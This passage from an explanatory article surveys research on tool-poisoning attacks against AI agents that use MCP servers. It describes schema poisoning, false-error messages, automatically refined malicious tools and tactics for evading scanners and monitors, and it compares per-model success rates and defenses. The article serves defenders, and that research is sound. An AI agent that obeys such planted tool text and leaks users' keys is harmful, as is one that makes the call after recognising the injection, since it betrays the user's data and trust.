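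The choice of framework made little difference overall. Nine of the 12 had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and Shaikh and Montaruli trace the exceptions to design features that were not meant as defenses. Pydantic AI had a rate of 16.6% because it rejects two tools with the same name, which blocked 14 scenarios. AG2, which rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed, had a rate of 4.6%. Smolagents, which presents tools to the model as Python code, had the highest rate, 34.4%.

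The success rate depended far more on the model, ranging from 0.4% with Claude Fable 5 (2 of 465 scored runs) to 49.7% with Amazon Nova Pro (245 of 493). Newer models have come out since July, so this range may no longer describe the best ones available.

A low attack success rate may reflect poor tool use rather than recognition of the attack, because a model that struggles to carry out the user's instructions may also fail to carry out the attacker's. DeepSeek-R1 (3.6%) and Gemma 3 27B (4.1%) had lower rates than GPT-5.5 (12.4%), but the researchers did not measure how well each model completed its tasks without an attack.

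### Schema fields and false errors

The Dynatrace results are less useful for judging CyberArk's two attacks separately. Of the 45 scenarios, 26 put the malicious text in the tool's description. The researchers defined separate classes for attacks through schema fields and through tool results, but their table of success rates has no row for either.

The highest rate in that table, 51.9%, is for the parameter binding class. Shaikh and Montaruli classify it as argument injection, a software flaw that lets an attacker influence the values passed to a command. In an agent, this means getting the model to fill a tool's parameters the way the attacker wants. That sounds similar to Kosman's test with a parameter named after an SSH key, but the study's main text does not describe the malicious tool. The class also has only 208 scored runs, about as many as a single scenario produces across all frameworks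 and models, so its high rate could reflect one well-made attack.

Annotations test Full-Schema Poisoning more clearly because they are part of the tool definition but separate from the description. Attacks through annotations succeeded in 24.3% of runs, almost as often as the main class of tool poisoning (27.2%). This supports Kosman's view that defenders should look beyond descriptions.

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured attacks through parameters separately from attacks through false errors. The researchers altered working tools, for example by adding an unneeded parameter or replacing the tool's output with a false error. The error contained an instruction for the agent to do something harmful, such as change a phone number stored in a file. The table gives success rates for six of the ten models tested and the averages for all ten.

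| Model | Instructions in description | Unneeded parameter | False error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.9% | 98.8% | 1.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.9% | 93.8% | 65.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 92.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 95.0% | 64.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 36.3% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9% | 46.3% | 19.0% |
| Average of all ten | 20.2% | 76.5% | 39.2% |

On average, both of the attacks that Kosman emphasized worked better than instructions in the description. But in the benchmark's example, the parameter was meant to leak only the language model's name, which is much less serious than leaking a private key and doesn't require the agent to open a file. A model that gives its name might refuse to read an SSH key, so 76.5% is not an estimate of how often Kosman's version would work.

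The false errors more closely resemble the Advanced Tool Poisoning Attack, because they succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action with another tool. GPT-5 almost never did so, but it filled in the unneeded parameter nearly every time, possibly because a false error contains an explicit order, which a model can learn to distrust, while a parameter looks like an ordinary field to fill in.

Zhang and colleagues also found that more capable models tended to be more vulnerable, which they attributed to better tool use and instruction following. The 2026 Dynatrace results don't fit that pattern, since the newest Claude models had the three lowest rates. The two studies used different attacks, so their rates are not directly comparable, but more capable models are evidently not always easier to hijack.

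*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, the study of tools on web pages, tested persuasive text placed only in the schema. The attack never worked on GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 but always worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the rates in this comparison are multiples of 20%, which suggests that each is based on very few runs.

The same study shows that a field's effect depends heavily on its surroundings. In one scenario, marking a malicious tool as read-only was enough to produce an average success rate of 87%. Across four scenarios with a differently named tool, the average was 6%. Kosman's conclusion that "no field is safe" therefore seems reasonable as a warning to defenders, who cannot know which model or combination of fields an attacker will choose, but it is a poor predictor of any particular field's effect.

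### Attacks refined through practice

In the studies above, the researchers mostly wrote the attacks in advance and did not adapt them to each agent. A real attacker could test and revise an attack before using it. *A2M* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated this process. After each attempt, a language model examined the execution trace, a record of the agent's steps, to find out why the attack had failed. It then rewrote the malicious tool's name and description so that agents would choose the tool, and the tool's output so that they would follow the attacker's instructions.

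The researchers refined their attacks on GLM-4.6, an open-weight model. The refined tools got the agent to hand over an access key in 65.9% of tasks, compared with 2.4% for tools written in a single attempt. Refinement cost about $3 for each combination of task and attack type. Tests with fixed attacks can therefore greatly underestimate what a patient attacker could achieve, at least when the attacker can practice on the model.

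Without further refinement, the same tools worked less well on four other models. They obtained the key in 35.1% of tasks with DeepSeek-V3.1, 18.9% with Qwen3-Max, 10.8% with Kimi K2 and none with GPT-5. GPT-5 called the malicious tool in 64.9% of tasks, so it was ignoring or refusing the instructions in the tool's output. Li and colleagues did not refine the attacks against GPT-5, and doing so might have raised the success rate.

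### CyberArk's four recommendations

Kosman first recommended static scanning, which searches for hidden instructions before a tool runs. He wanted scanners to cover every field of the tool's definition, as well as its source code. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that looked for typical instruction wording, encoded text and descriptions longer than 500 characters. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios (44.4%) and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%). Six of the nine false alarms came from legitimate references to another tool.

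That scanner read only descriptions, so one that read the whole tool definition would probably catch more, including the instruction in Kosman's invented "extra" field. It would still have trouble detecting a parameter whose name only labels the information the attacker wants. It would also miss the malicious message in Kosman's weather scenario, which is in neither the tool's definition nor its code.

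A language model could recognize attacks that fixed patterns miss. Li and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, the names, descriptions and outputs of their malicious tools. It flagged between 5.0% and 32.5% of them, depending on the type of attack, and flagged no harmless tools. A stronger model might do better.

Another option is to run the tool before trusting it. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) describes a system that runs tools in a restricted environment and traces what text would reach the model. This could expose a calculator that returns a false error, if the test triggers the error. A malicious server can avoid detection by working normally during the test, the tactic that *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) focuses on.

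Kosman's second recommendation was for clients to accept only vetted schema structures and parameters. This could block the "extra" field, much as Cursor's own checks stopped two of his poisoned schemas. But `content_from_reading_ssh_id_rsa` is a valid name for an ordinary text parameter, so a check of the schema's format alone will accept it. Catching it requires a person or a model to review whether an addition tool needs that information.

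Clients can also restrict the data that goes into a tool's parameters. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, the researchers intercepted calls to third-party tools and limited which parameters could receive values. The success rates of three attacks, which had ranged from 36% to 61%, fell to zero. The agent still called the malicious tool in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker. Deciding which parameters to allow is difficult. Zhang and colleagues warn that blocking a required one can make the whole call fail.

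Third, Kosman recommended monitoring agents as they run, especially for tools that request sensitive data and for unexpected tool calls right after an error. Agents often need another tool to fix a genuine error, so blocking all such calls would also block legitimate ones. The monitor has to check whether each call fits the user's task.

*VIGIL* (2026) describes a system for making that judgment. Before any tool runs, the system breaks the user's request into expected steps, then verifies the agent's actions before they take effect. Its test attacks include false errors in tool results. The approach suits the weather scenario because reading a private key is not a step in checking the weather. It is harder to apply to open-ended requests, where even an uncompromised agent cannot list every step in advance.

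*TrustShiftProbe* proposes SHIELD, a monitor that builds a baseline from a server's responses during an initial period and compares later responses with it. This could detect a weather service that returns temperatures for weeks and then starts sending long error messages. If the service sent false errors from the beginning, they could become part of the baseline.

Measured results for monitoring are mixed. Zhang and colleagues tested MCIP, a model trained to spot risky tool interactions. It reduced the average attack success rate from 40.4% to 28.7%, but the share of user tasks completed also fell, from 56.5% to 48.9%. These averages cover 12 types of attack, so they do not show how well MCIP handled false errors.

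Li and colleagues got a larger reduction with information-flow control, a method that tracks where data came from and where it may go. They labeled tool outputs as untrusted and sensitive local files as confidential, then checked each later call against a policy. On GLM-4.6, against an attack tuned to that model, theft of the access key fell from 65.9% of tasks to 20.6%. That is a big improvement, but the remaining theft rate is still too high for a user with a valuable key.

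Finally, Kosman wanted developers to train or prompt models to be suspicious when a failing tool requests something like an SSH key. The best evidence that training can help is how widely models differed in the Dynatrace study. The attack success rate was 14.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.9% for its successor, Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 8 of 530 runs and explicitly refused in 223, citing the poisoned description. But the rate for Mistral Large rose from 21.6% in version 2 to 43.7% in version 3, so users cannot assume that a newer model is safer.

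In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but still made the harmful call. Shaikh and Montaruli caution that their scenarios come from published techniques, which some models may have encountered in training. Unfamiliar attacks could succeed more often. Even so, choosing a resistant model looks like the most effective step for a developer building on an existing framework.

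### Pinning, sandboxing and least privilege

Other common proposals depend less on recognizing malicious text. The table shows how each applies to a server that its operator has made malicious.

| Defense | Full-Schema Poisoning | Advanced Tool Poisoning Attack | Rug pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning definitions by hash | Only if the poison arrives after approval | No protection | Detects the changed definition |
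| Sandboxing the server | Does not stop the text; may stop a local server forwarding data | Same | Same |
| Least privilege for the agent | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |

Pinning, the fingerprint check that Invariant Labs proposed, uses a hash (a short code computed from the definition's text) as the fingerprint. To detect Full-Schema Poisoning introduced after approval, the hash must cover the whole definition, not only the description. Pinning doesn't catch a definition that was malicious from the start, and it doesn't check outputs, which are not part of the definition.

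Pinning also doesn't show whether the approved software is malicious. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) reports that a malicious release with a valid signature and a pinned version still disclosed data in 9 of 15 scripted runs. Combining confinement with information-flow control reduced this to 3 runs, and the paper's own method, which limits the items each running copy of a tool can see, reduced it to none.

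Sandboxing helps stop a malicious local server from stealing files directly, but the server's text still reaches the model. For example, the smolagents framework offers sandboxed execution, which limits damage from the code an agent runs but does not change poisoned tool descriptions.

Restricting a server's network connections also leaves a gap, because data can still leak through a permitted destination. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* reports a test of MCPGuard, which limits where a tool can send data. A malicious release collected information from earlier calls and added it to a request to an approved text-recognition service. The data leaked in all three trials under every configuration of MCPGuard.

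Least privilege means giving an agent only the tools and data it needs for the task. It works the same way whether the malicious text came from a schema, an error message or a changed definition, because an agent that cannot read a private key cannot send it. *MCPShield* (2026) applies a strict version to the tools themselves. Its sandbox blocks all web domains and file paths except those the operator allows. This takes extra setup, and coding agents still need to read files.

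The application that runs the agent is the natural place to enforce such limits, since it can see the user's task and block a call. In *MCP-DPT*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) mapped each attack on MCP to the part of the system best placed to stop it, then compared this mapping with existing defenses. Those defenses focused mostly on the tools, and the application was one of the layers with persistent gaps.
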